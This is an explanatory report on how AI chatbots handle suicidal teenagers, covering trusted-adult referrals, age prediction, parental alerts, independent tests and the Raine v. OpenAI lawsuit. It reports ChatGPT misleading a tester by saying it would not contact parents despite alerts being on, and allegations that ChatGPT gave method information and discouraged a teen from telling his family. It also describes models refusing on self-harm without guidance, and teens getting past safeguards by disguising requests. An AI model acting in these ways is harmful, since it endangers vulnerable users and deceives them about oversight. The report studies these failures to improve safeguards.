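The most striking evidence that adults can help comes from a trial of the Youth-Nominated Support Team, a programme for teenagers leaving psychiatric hospital. Between 2002 and 2005, researchers recruited 448 adolescents aged 13 to 17 from two American hospitals. All had attempted suicide or had serious suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 225 to usual treatment and 223 to usual treatment plus the programme.

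On average, teenagers in the programme named 3.4 "caring adults" from their family, school or community. These adults attended a session about the teenager's difficulties, the treatment plan, warning signs and how to communicate. Staff then supported them with weekly phone calls for three months.

King, Arango and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, checked national death records 11 to 14 years later. Thirteen participants from the usual-treatment group had died (5.8%), compared with two from the programme group (0.9%). The death rate was between six and seven times as high in the usual-treatment group (hazard ratio 6.62), but with so few deaths, the plausible range was very wide, from 1.49 to 29.35.

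These figures call for caution because they include deaths from all causes. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019) reports three confirmed suicides in the usual-treatment group and one in the programme group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mortality was also one of several outcomes examined and had not been chosen in advance as a main one, which makes a chance finding more likely. The programme reduced suicidal thoughts at six weeks but not at 12 months, and had no clear effect on suicide attempts during that first year. Lasting relationships with the nominated adults might explain a benefit that appeared only years later, but the trial provides no direct evidence of this.

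Arnold Ventures recommends repeating the trial, and SPRC's *Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention and Long-Term Mortality* also states that more research is needed. Find Trial's *Combining the Youth-Nominated Support Team with CBT for Black adolescents* describes a current pilot that combines a computer-assisted version of the intervention with therapy. The planned enrolment is 15 teenagers, which is far too few to detect an effect on deaths.

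A wider review, *Mortality in adolescents after therapeutic intervention for self-harm* (Mughal, Young and colleagues, 2025), combined 24 trials with 3,470 adolescents, including the trial that King and colleagues followed up. Sixteen of the trials had a family component. Six adolescents died in the treatment groups and 15 in the comparison groups, but the pooled difference in mortality was close to zero and not statistically significant. If the review used the same counts as King and colleagues, that trial accounted for 13 of the 15 deaths in the comparison groups, and the other 23 trials had two deaths in the comparison groups and four in the treatment groups.

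Deaths were so rare that the review could easily have missed an effect on them. But it found that treatment reduced the share of adolescents who attempted suicide by about 5 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 9 points. That estimate came from six trials of varied treatments, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from involving families.

Connecting a teenager to care is closer to what a chatbot's referral is meant to do. *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm*, a review of randomised trials, reports that brief programmes in emergency departments, including one that involved the family, had advantages in linking young people to outpatient treatment. These studies give reasonable support for bringing in adults, though the effect on deaths remains uncertain. The programmes also involved much more than a suggestion, since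 professionals ran them and the nominated adults received guidance and weekly calls. An adult who gets a teenager's text may have had no preparation.

### When a parent is the wrong first choice

For many teenagers, a parent is the best person to tell. A parent can stay with them through the night, keep the means of self-harm away from them, and arrange treatment. But a chatbot that always says "tell your parents" will sometimes send a teenager to the person who is hurting them. It may also expose a teenager to rejection if explaining their distress would reveal that they are gay or transgender. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2021), in *Disclosure of Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Sexual and Gender Identities*, note that young people in these groups are more likely than their peers to have self-injurious thoughts, so chatbots will encounter such cases.

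Even where home is safe, the fear that parents will find out can stop a teenager from telling anyone. Fox, Bettis and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 who had received mental health treatment and had a history of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Up to 1,495 answered each question. Their most common reason for not being honest with a therapist or doctor was worry that the clinician would tell their parents. Other common reasons were fear of hospital, fear of worrying their parents, and shame.

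Nearly half (48%) said a mental health provider had told a parent without their permission or forced them to tell a parent themselves. Teenagers who had experienced only this kind of disclosure were the most likely to hide their thoughts from a therapist afterwards. Those whose therapists had always involved them, by asking permission or helping them tell a parent, mostly reported no damage to their relationships, and many said they had become more open in therapy.

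These are correlations based on teenagers' memories, and therapists may have been more likely to act without permission when the danger was greater or the family relationship was already poor. Fox and colleagues recruited through Instagram advertisements. Most participants were girls, and many people dropped out of the 45-minute survey. However, they cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which adolescents were 7% less likely to disclose suicidal thoughts when a consent form warned that researchers might inform their parents or other professionals.

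The survey was about therapists and doctors, but teenagers may react similarly if they expect a chatbot to disclose what they say. This is a possible drawback of sending alerts without their agreement. Fox and colleagues accept that a provider sometimes has to tell a parent when the risk is high and imminent. In less urgent cases, they recommend deciding with the teenager what to share.

Teenagers may be reluctant to tell a parent for very different reasons. One who doesn't want to worry a parent may only need help starting the conversation, while one who fears violence at home needs a way to reach safety without involving that parent. Either might say "I can't tell my mum", so the chatbot has to ask why.

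### The trusted adult and the limits of that advice

Suggesting a trusted adult instead of naming a parent avoids assuming that home is safe. It also resembles the Youth-Nominated Support Team, in which teenagers chose their own supporters. Most teenagers in these studies had been willing to tell someone. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, 78% of those with a history of suicidal thoughts had told someone about them. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors* found a similar share, 75%, in a crisis unit, although parents had to accompany their children there and may often have known already.

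A lonely teenager who is told to find a trusted adult may be unable to think of anyone, and the suggestion could make them feel lonelier. Specific examples are easier to consider than a general category, so a chatbot might mention an aunt, a coach, a school nurse or a friend's parent. If none fits, the teenager can first tell a crisis line specialist, who can help them work out whom to tell next.

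A trusted adult may also be unable to keep the conversation private. Therapists have to inform parents in some circumstances, and other professionals may also have to tell someone, so a chatbot should never promise that an adult will keep a secret. It can suggest that the teenager first ask, "If I tell you something serious, who would you have to tell?" The teenager then knows what to expect before deciding how much to share.

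Teenagers can also trust the wrong person. The adult they feel closest to may be grooming them and may have asked for secrecy. If a teenager describes an adult in that way, the chatbot should suggest someone else. Under the criteria used by Mock and colleagues, a response should acknowledge the concern without blame, check for immediate danger and suggest a feasible route to protection.

Many teenagers would rather tell a friend. Participants in the survey by Fox and colleagues had told friends about self-harm and suicidal thoughts more often than they had told parents or professionals. A chatbot can suggest that a friend sit with the teenager while they tell an adult. It should still encourage the teenager to involve an adult, because the friend may be just as young and shouldn't be solely responsible for keeping someone safe.

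Finally, the adult may not know how to respond. *Suicide prevention program on suicidal behaviors and mental wellbeing*, a review of prevention programmes, reports that training parents and teachers generally improves their knowledge of suicide, but that evidence of changes in their behaviour is limited. A chatbot could give the adult something useful to do straight away by including a request in the teenager's message, such as "please just sit with me" or "please help me call someone."

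### Ask, persuade, refer

Gatekeeper training teaches people without clinical qualifications, such as teachers and neighbours, to help someone who may be suicidal. In one well-known programme, Question, Persuade, Refer, they learn to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them with it. Asking directly is worthwhile because people don't always volunteer that they are having suicidal thoughts. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, teenagers were more likely to have disclosed self-harm or suicidal thoughts to providers who had asked about them.

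Judged by this sequence, current chatbots are good at referring, fairly good at asking, and poor at persuading. Persuading here mostly means finding out what keeps someone from getting help and helping to solve that problem, without pressure. The chatbots in the study by Nepal and colleagues almost never did this. Gatekeeper training itself isn't proven to work. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of systematic reviews, concludes that school prevention programmes as a whole probably reduce suicidal thoughts and attempts but have an unclear effect on help-seeking.

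Imagine a teenager who has told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, is not in immediate danger, and doesn't want to tell a parent. One chatbot replies, "I'm sorry you're going through this. Please call or text 988. Someone is there to help at any hour." When the teenager declines, it sends the same message again.

Another chatbot replies, "Okay, it doesn't have to start with your parents. What makes telling them feel hard? Are you worried about upsetting them, or would it not be safe? Maybe there's someone else, like an aunt, a coach or a school counsellor. We could write the first text together. It could just say, 'I'm having a really hard time and don't want to be alone with it. Can we talk today?' If things get worse or you feel you might act on these thoughts, call or text 988 right away, or 911 if you're in immediate danger."

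A reply that gives only a hotline number is short and clear, can't misjudge the teenager's family, and offers a number that works at any hour. If the teenager is about to act, the chatbot should give that number first and leave questions about family for later. But in less urgent moments, repeating the number gives the teenager nothing new to consider and leaves it unclear whether they are reluctant to involve the parent, make a phone call or tell anyone at all.

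The fuller reply gives the teenager more ways to accept help. Sending a prewritten text takes less effort than starting a conversation, and the reply still includes the crisis line. But the longer reply may be too much for someone who is overwhelmed, and its questions could keep the teenager talking to the chatbot instead of a person. A chatbot could reduce both problems by asking one question at a time and suggesting someone to contact in every reply.

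The teenager's answer should also change what the chatbot suggests next. The barriers in this table, except for danger at home, were among the most common in the survey by Fox and colleagues. The responses are examples of what a chatbot could offer.

| What makes telling hard | What the chatbot could offer |
|---|---|
| Parents might find out | Another adult, and a way to ask first what that person would have to share |
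| Parents would be upset | A short message that says what the teenager needs tonight |
| Fear of going to hospital | An honest statement that it can't predict this, and a suggestion to ask a clinician how such decisions work |
| Shame | The option of showing someone a written message instead of saying it aloud |
| Danger at home | A check on immediate safety, then an adult outside the home or the emergency services |

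Current models can produce replies like these. In one conversation published by Mock and colleagues, about a physical health worry, GPT-6.1 Sol asked what was making it difficult to contact a clinic. The simulated teenager said their parents had dismissed the worry before. The chatbot then drafted a text to the parents and suggested a relative or a school nurse in case they dismissed it again. It handled this barrier well, though it later gave in when the teenager pressed for a diagnosis.

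A teenager can copy the wording above and text it to whoever feels safest, without a chatbot's help. A worried parent can ask directly about suicidal thoughts, listen to the answer, and agree with the teenager on who else to tell.

### No trial has compared the two replies

No trial has yet shown which of the two replies leads more teenagers to seek help. Little research has examined even the simpler question of whether young people use the crisis lines that online services show them automatically, according to Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*. They ran a randomised test of a single-session programme on social media meant to increase the use of crisis resources.

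Other researchers have tested whether referrals work better when they address a person's barriers to seeking help. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock evaluated a brief automated programme for users of the mental health app Koko who appeared to be in crisis. The trial had 39,450 participants, according to a listing by Veeva, and the researchers followed up several hours later to see who had used crisis services. Van der Burgt's trial compared general advice with a short message tailored to each person's reason for not contacting the Dutch helpline.

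These trials concern crisis services, not a teenager's decision to tell an adult, so they don't show which reply is better. But they do show that researchers can randomly assign people in distress to different automated messages and measure what they do next. A chatbot company could test the two replies the same way, while giving everyone in immediate danger the crisis number first. It would need to ask teenagers later whether they had contacted anyone, who it was, and whether telling that person had made things better or worse.

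Such a trial would need only about 1,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 10% contacted someone after the hotline-only reply and 13% did so after the fuller one. The company would need to recruit more than that because some participants would not answer the follow-up questions. Those who had told nobody might be the least likely to reply.

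## Recognising teenage users and alerting parents

Some companies no longer rely entirely on the teenager to contact someone. OpenAI and Meta now notify a parent when a conversation suggests that a teenager may be in serious danger. They can do this only if they have recognised that the user is a teenager, applied their teen settings and linked the account to the parent's. A classifier also has to flag the conversation, and a person usually reviews it before the company tells anyone.

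### Estimating a user's age

Users enter their age when they open a ChatGPT account, and some teenagers enter a false one. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a second check. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes it as a model that estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, lists signals including the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can change, so an account that starts in the adult version may later move to the teen version.

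If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, using a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI does not receive them. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is "not perfect" but gives no error rate.

Treating a teenager as an adult is a more serious error than treating an adult as a teenager. The teenager may go without teen protections during a crisis, while the adult has stricter settings until they verify their age. This is a good reason to use the teen version when a user's age is uncertain. Google similarly applies safer settings if it can't confirm that a user is old enough. Its signals include the age of the account, the user's activity and whether the account has a form of payment.

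OpenAI's system did badly in an independent test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents, sending about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

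In *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) reported OpenAI's response that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of a stated age, can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. The seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have moved. But two weeks is a long time compared with a suicidal crisis, and a user who says they are 13 has given a strong reason to apply the full protections straight away. Age prediction can also do little for someone who is logged out, because its signals come from the account.

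Anthropic allows only adults to use Claude, so it needs age checks to keep teenagers out, whereas OpenAI uses them to decide which version of ChatGPT a user gets. A teenager who passes as an adult on either service gets a product meant for adults. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

### What teen settings change

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT applies this version automatically if users give an age in that range or the system estimates that they are under 18. It consists of settings, hidden instructions, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. The changes include break reminders, cues that ChatGPT is an AI, study tools, and extra safeguards on subjects such as self-harm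 and eating disorders.

These safeguards follow OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, part of the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI says four commitments guide its work for teenagers: putting safety first, pointing them to offline support, treating them as teenagers, and being open about how it intends the chatbot to behave. Under the principles, ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or consciousness, or help them hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver.

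Meta AI's default setting for teenagers limits sensitive content, and parents can choose a stricter one, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026). More than 75 clinicians who specialise in teen mental health reviewed Meta AI's replies to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta says it is using their feedback to make sure the chatbot acknowledges a teenager's feelings and doesn't end the conversation too abruptly.

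EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features* reported that Google has added limits meant to stop Gemini from acting as a companion to minors. According to KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*, Gemini also directs users to a crisis line when a conversation suggests a crisis. Common Sense Media had rated Gemini's teen version "High" risk in September 2025, before these changes, and its *Gemini with Teen Protections* found that the teen version could not consistently recognise signs of distress.

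The Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT before and after the new teen settings launched in August. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts in both periods from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The table gives the results for those 201 prompts as shares of replies.

| What the reply did | Before the launch | After the launch |
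|---|---|---|
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a crisis line, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT generally did not give out method information before or after the launch, and clinicians judged much of what it wrote afterwards to be sound. It also suggested telling a trusted adult more often, which is welcome. But in replies about suicide and self-harm, the share that named a crisis line fell from 88% to 77%. Before the launch, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

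The teen settings may not be the cause, since OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI said its own, larger-scale data recorded an increase in crisis-line resources shown to under-18s during that period. Both results could be correct, because a set of test prompts doesn't have the same mix of subjects as real conversations.

The rules on emotional dependence seemed to have little effect. The institute ran another 168 prompts, about everyday life and relationships, on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. In most cases the replies before and after the launch were functionally identical, and ChatGPT still described preferences and feelings of its own. The testers found no meaningful difference between the replies to the younger and older users.

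### How far models adapt to a child's age

Other research suggests that models can adapt a great deal if they know a child's age. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) introduced *KIDBench*, a child-safety benchmark for ages 7 to 11. They wrote 500 questions that children might ask and put them to 13 models in three ways: with no sign that the user was a child, with wording that implied it, and with a system instruction that gave the age range. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including safe content, emotional support and whether it directed the child to an appropriate adult.

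When nothing indicated the user's age, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Scores rose by 0.89 points on average when the age was implied, and by a further 0.78 when it was stated. With a stated age, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. The teen-aware prompt in the *SAFE-Teen* tests had a similar benefit for older users, but it did not help models notice indirect risk.

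Models scored low when they had no sign of the user's age, partly because the judge still applied children's standards to their replies. But a real child who asks the same question gets the same unsuitable reply. The gap between the scores with and without a sign of age roughly measures how much less suitable the replies are for a child when the company doesn't recognise their age.

The most common failures were explanations unsuited to a child (88.0% of replies with no sign of age) and inadequate safeguarding (79.6%). A problem specific to self-harm was that 83.8% of replies on the subject refused without giving enough guidance. Scores also fell in longer conversations, by 0.959 points at the worst stage.

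*KIDBench* provides little evidence about how well models adapt to a 15-year-old, who needs more privacy and more detailed explanations than an eight-year-old. It does help explain why the failed age test was dangerous. When ChatGPT acknowledged that a user was 13, its replies may have become more suitable for that age, but the account still lacked the teen settings. A parent who saw those replies could easily assume the protections were on.

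### Linking a parent's account

Teen settings apply without a parent's involvement, but alerts require a parent's account to be linked to the teenager's. In ChatGPT, either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation to link accounts, and the other has to accept it, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian. The parent can manage selected settings and block access during chosen hours, but cannot read the teenager's conversations. Either can end the link at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older.

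Alerts can take a few hours to become available after the accounts are linked. OpenAI says it uses this time to check the parent's identity, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). "Could you imagine if we connected a teen to the wrong parent", a representative asked, "or even worse, a bad actor?" The concern is reasonable because a stranger or abuser could use a link to learn when a teenager is vulnerable. But a parent who becomes worried one evening and sets up the controls may not get alerts that night.

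Meta sends its alerts to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. A child under 13 can use Google's Gemini only if a parent turns on access through Family Link, Google's parental controls app. Google emails the parent when the child first uses the chatbot. *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) announced on 1 December that parents can now adjust these controls by asking a Gemini-powered assistant.

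Parental controls protect few teenagers if few families turn them on, so making them easier to use may help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that most families get no benefit from parental controls because many parents never turn them on or find them confusing. It bases this mainly on experience with social media. OpenAI's and Meta's descriptions of their alerts don't include how many teenagers have a linked parent.

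### From a flag to an alert

After OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, its alerts to parents initially covered suicide, self-harm and violence. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes how software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. In September 2026, OpenAI added alerts about possible disordered eating. An alert gives the type of concern and may include sources of support, but never includes the conversation. OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour, and warns that they are not real-time monitoring.

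In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts to parents about teenagers' conversations with Meta AI in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and planned to extend them worldwide by the end of the year. A person reviews every flagged chat. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) describes other alerts, which tell parents when a teenager repeatedly searches Instagram for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. Supervising parents worldwide have been able to receive these since August.

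In early November 2026, Gemini could not report a child's conversations to parents. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, described signs that Google was building this feature.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets users over 18 nominate one adult, such as a friend or relative, to be alerted about self-harm concerns. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send a brief notification without any chat details.

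Companies can also contact the emergency services. Meta is building a way to do this when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide, whether the user is an adult or a teenager. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in 2025. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might involve law enforcement in rare cases of acute distress, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*. In its current guide to parental controls, OpenAI tells parents to call the emergency services themselves if someone may be in immediate danger.

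### How many alerts would be correct

Neither OpenAI nor Meta gives error rates for its alerts, but a calculation with invented rates shows why the companies have people review them. Suppose 1,000,000 teenagers use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk, the same proportion as in OpenAI's weekly estimate for users of all ages. The hypothetical classifier described earlier catches 90% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,350 teenagers correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

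Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and dismiss 95% of the false ones. The company could also raise the classifier's threshold, so that it catches only 60% of the teenagers at risk but wrongly flags just 0.1% of the others. All these rates are illustrative.

| System | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct | Teenagers at risk whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
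| Original threshold, no review | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Higher threshold, no review | 900 | 999 | 47% | 600 |
| Original threshold, with review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |
| Higher threshold, with review | 810 | 50 | 94% | 690 |

Human review improves the original system much more than raising the threshold does, and misses fewer teenagers. It also seems affordable. The original threshold produces about 67 flags an hour, so if each takes five minutes to review, six people on duty could keep up, though busy times would require more. The drawback for users is that strangers read some very private conversations, most of them from teenagers who are not at risk.

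Combining review with the higher threshold gives the most accurate alerts. Compared with review at the original threshold, it spares 449 families a false alarm but misses 405 more teenagers at risk. It is the better choice only if a false alarm does almost as much harm as failing to alert the parents of a teenager at risk. For most families, a false alarm surely does less harm than that, which supports Meta's decision to alert parents in ambiguous cases, as long as a person has reviewed the chat.

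The table's figures also apply only if the company recognises every teenager and links every teenager's account to a parent's. If it recognised 70% of them and 20% of those had a linked parent, review at the original threshold would send correct alerts to the parents of only about 170 of the 1,500 teenagers at risk, or 11%. Doubling the number of linked accounts would raise that to about 340, whereas a perfect classifier and perfect reviewers would raise it only to 210. Companies should therefore publish how many families use these controls as well as how accurate the alerts are.

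### What tests of the alerts found

The Youth AI Safety Institute ran a dedicated test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. It created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. The conversations lasted from less than five minutes to an hour, and all contained explicit disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

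The institute also recorded alerts during its longer tests, in which a single account discussed many mental health conditions over several weeks. Before the August launch, one account produced two alerts across 990 prompts, one arriving three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, another account produced two alerts across 450 prompts, and both arrived within an hour of testing on the subject.

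OpenAI disputes what the dedicated test shows. It told ABC News that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company told the institute that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before the controls fully work. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and it stood by its conclusions.

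It did not say how many accounts were in each group, which affects how strong the evidence is. If 13 accounts had been ready to send alerts, zero alerts would be statistically compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 25%. If only five had been ready, the true rate could be as high as 52%. Either would still be a poor rate for explicit disclosures, but the test can't show that alerts never work on new accounts.

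The institute suggests that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious any one disclosure is. That is possible, and if so, a teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time gets little protection. But the accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for longer and had paid subscriptions, while the new accounts were free. A better test would vary one of these factors at a time.

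The number of alerts in the longer tests is also hard to interpret. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the 450 later prompts warranted a crisis resource, but a parent doesn't need an alert for each one, since a single alert could reasonably cover a whole evening's conversation. More worryingly, ChatGPT sent no further alerts on either subject when similar conversations continued, which may lead a parent to conclude that the danger has passed. The alerts also didn't give the time of the conversation.

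When the institute tested mental health apps made for teenagers, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. This suggests that detection and review need not take hours, although those apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. If anything, this funding would give it a reason to be lenient, but it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

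### Whether to alert a parent

The best argument for alerts is that a parent may be the only person who can act in time. Many young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody, so a parent who is close enough to help may not know that anything is wrong. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, supported Meta's alerts on these grounds, while accepting that teenagers have a right to privacy.

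The most dangerous part of a crisis can pass within minutes, so even an alert within an hour may come too late. The chatbot therefore still needs to reply well at first, by asking about safety and suggesting contacting someone nearby. An alert may be more useful for preventing the next crisis, since suicidal thoughts often return.

Privacy matters partly because teenagers who fear their parents will find out may stop being honest, as the survey by Fox and colleagues suggested. ChatGPT can make this worse by misleading teenagers about alerts. On one linked account with alerts turned on, it told a tester that it would not contact their parents. That may be literally true of the chatbot, but OpenAI could still have sent an alert, and a teenager who learned this afterwards would have good reason to feel deceived. Before a crisis, a chatbot should explain that a parent may receive an alert, what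 it would contain and that the parent can't read the conversation.

A correct alert can endanger a teenager whose home is unsafe. If 5% of the 1,215 correct alerts in the earlier example went to a parent who was hurting the teenager, that would be about 61 alerts a week for every million users. The 5% is invented, and such families may be less likely to link accounts, but an abusive parent might insist on a link to gain control. Reviewers who read the conversation could look for signs that the parent is the danger, but OpenAI and Meta don't say whether theirs do.

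Chatbots can also refer users to a relative who may be harming them. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to questions suggesting that a parent or another family member might be causing harm. In 24.6% of the replies, the model recommended a parent or family member without checking whether that person was safe. Only 30.8% explicitly recommended an adult who was outside the family or not involved.

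The Trusted Contact feature offers a partial solution, but OpenAI restricts it to adults. A version for teenagers could let them nominate an aunt, a coach or a school counsellor as well as a parent, as the Youth-Nominated Support Team did. It could also keep the step in which ChatGPT tells the user that their contact may receive an alert and helps them start the conversation themselves. OpenAI's guide to parental controls mentions no such step for teenagers. The company would have to carefully verify each nominated adult, because a teenager might choose someone who is grooming them.

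Teenagers who dislike monitoring may also unlink their accounts, log out, give a false age or move to another service. The tests can't show how often this happens, because adults ran all the accounts. An alert system that drove teenagers to companion apps could leave them worse off, because those apps had much higher rates of harmful conversations than ChatGPT in the study by Liao and colleagues. These risks are a reason to send few alerts, explain them clearly and give good replies to users whose age is unknown.

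Alerting a parent is easiest to justify when a reviewer believes the teenager is in imminent danger and nothing in the conversation suggests that the parent is a threat. If the parent may be the threat, the company needs to contact someone else, such as the emergency services. In less urgent cases, the chatbot can first help the teenager decide whom to tell.

A parent who receives an alert should talk to the teenager straight away. OpenAI's guide suggests asking about immediate safety, listening without judgement, and helping the teenager to contact someone they trust, a professional or a crisis line. In the United States, parents can also call or text 988 for advice, and should call 911 if the teenager is in immediate danger. Worried parents should ask even if they have had no alert, because the lack of one is weak evidence that a teenager is safe.

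## Lawsuits and laws

When a teenager disguises a question about self-harm and a chatbot answers it, the company can argue the teenager misused the product. The family can reply that a safeguard is defective if a distressed 16-year-old can get around it. The best-known lawsuit to raise this dispute, *Raine v. OpenAI*, has not reached a verdict.

Some of these cases involve young people who died. Anyone who finds them hard to read or is having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any hour in the United States, or find a local line through Find A Helpline. Telling someone nearby also helps.

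### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, four months after their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT, which Adam had first used for homework, gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. Their lawyers called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", the Daily Journal reported.

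The Raines' allegation that ChatGPT steered their son away from his family may matter as much as their allegation that it gave him method information. A disguised request might explain why a chatbot gave method information, but it doesn't explain why one would steer a teenager away from his family. If the Raines prove that ChatGPT did this, OpenAI will find it harder to blame disguised requests.

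The parents also argue that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In October 2025 the family amended their claim to allege intentional misconduct. OpenAI's guidelines from July 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse conversations about self-harm, TIME reported. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed it instead to stay in the conversation but not encourage self-harm. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, says the company relaxed its safeguards to keep people engaged. To succeed on this claim, the family must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them.

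The change in the guidelines is weak evidence of misconduct by itself. OpenAI could have had a good clinical reason for it, because abrupt refusals can feel like rejection. Continuing the conversation is dangerous when the chatbot gives information about methods or takes the place of other people. The family's case will be stronger if internal documents show why OpenAI made the change and what it knew about the likely results.

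### What OpenAI answered and what it has admitted

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. It also argues that he broke its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safeguards by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

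Edelson called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

Both sides' accounts are claims, and a court will have to establish what ChatGPT wrote, in what order, and how it affected Adam. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats and left out context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

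Outside the case, OpenAI has admitted that some of its safeguards may fail in long conversations (Los Angeles Times, 2025). This supports the family's general description of the product, but it is not an admission that the safeguards failed Adam, that the product was legally defective, or that OpenAI knew about the weakness before he died.

The figure of 100 referrals could help either side. If it is accurate, ChatGPT did not simply ignore the danger, but it also had strong evidence of risk and therefore a reason to withhold method information, whatever purpose Adam then gave. The number of referrals does not show whether ChatGPT withheld that information.

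OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). This is the company's account, and it doesn't establish how anyone responded to him. If he did write this, telling him again to contact someone would have been a poor reply, because he needed help finding another person and explaining how serious things were.

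### How product law treats misuse

The *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. A company is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care, but under strict liability even a careful company can be liable for selling a defective product.
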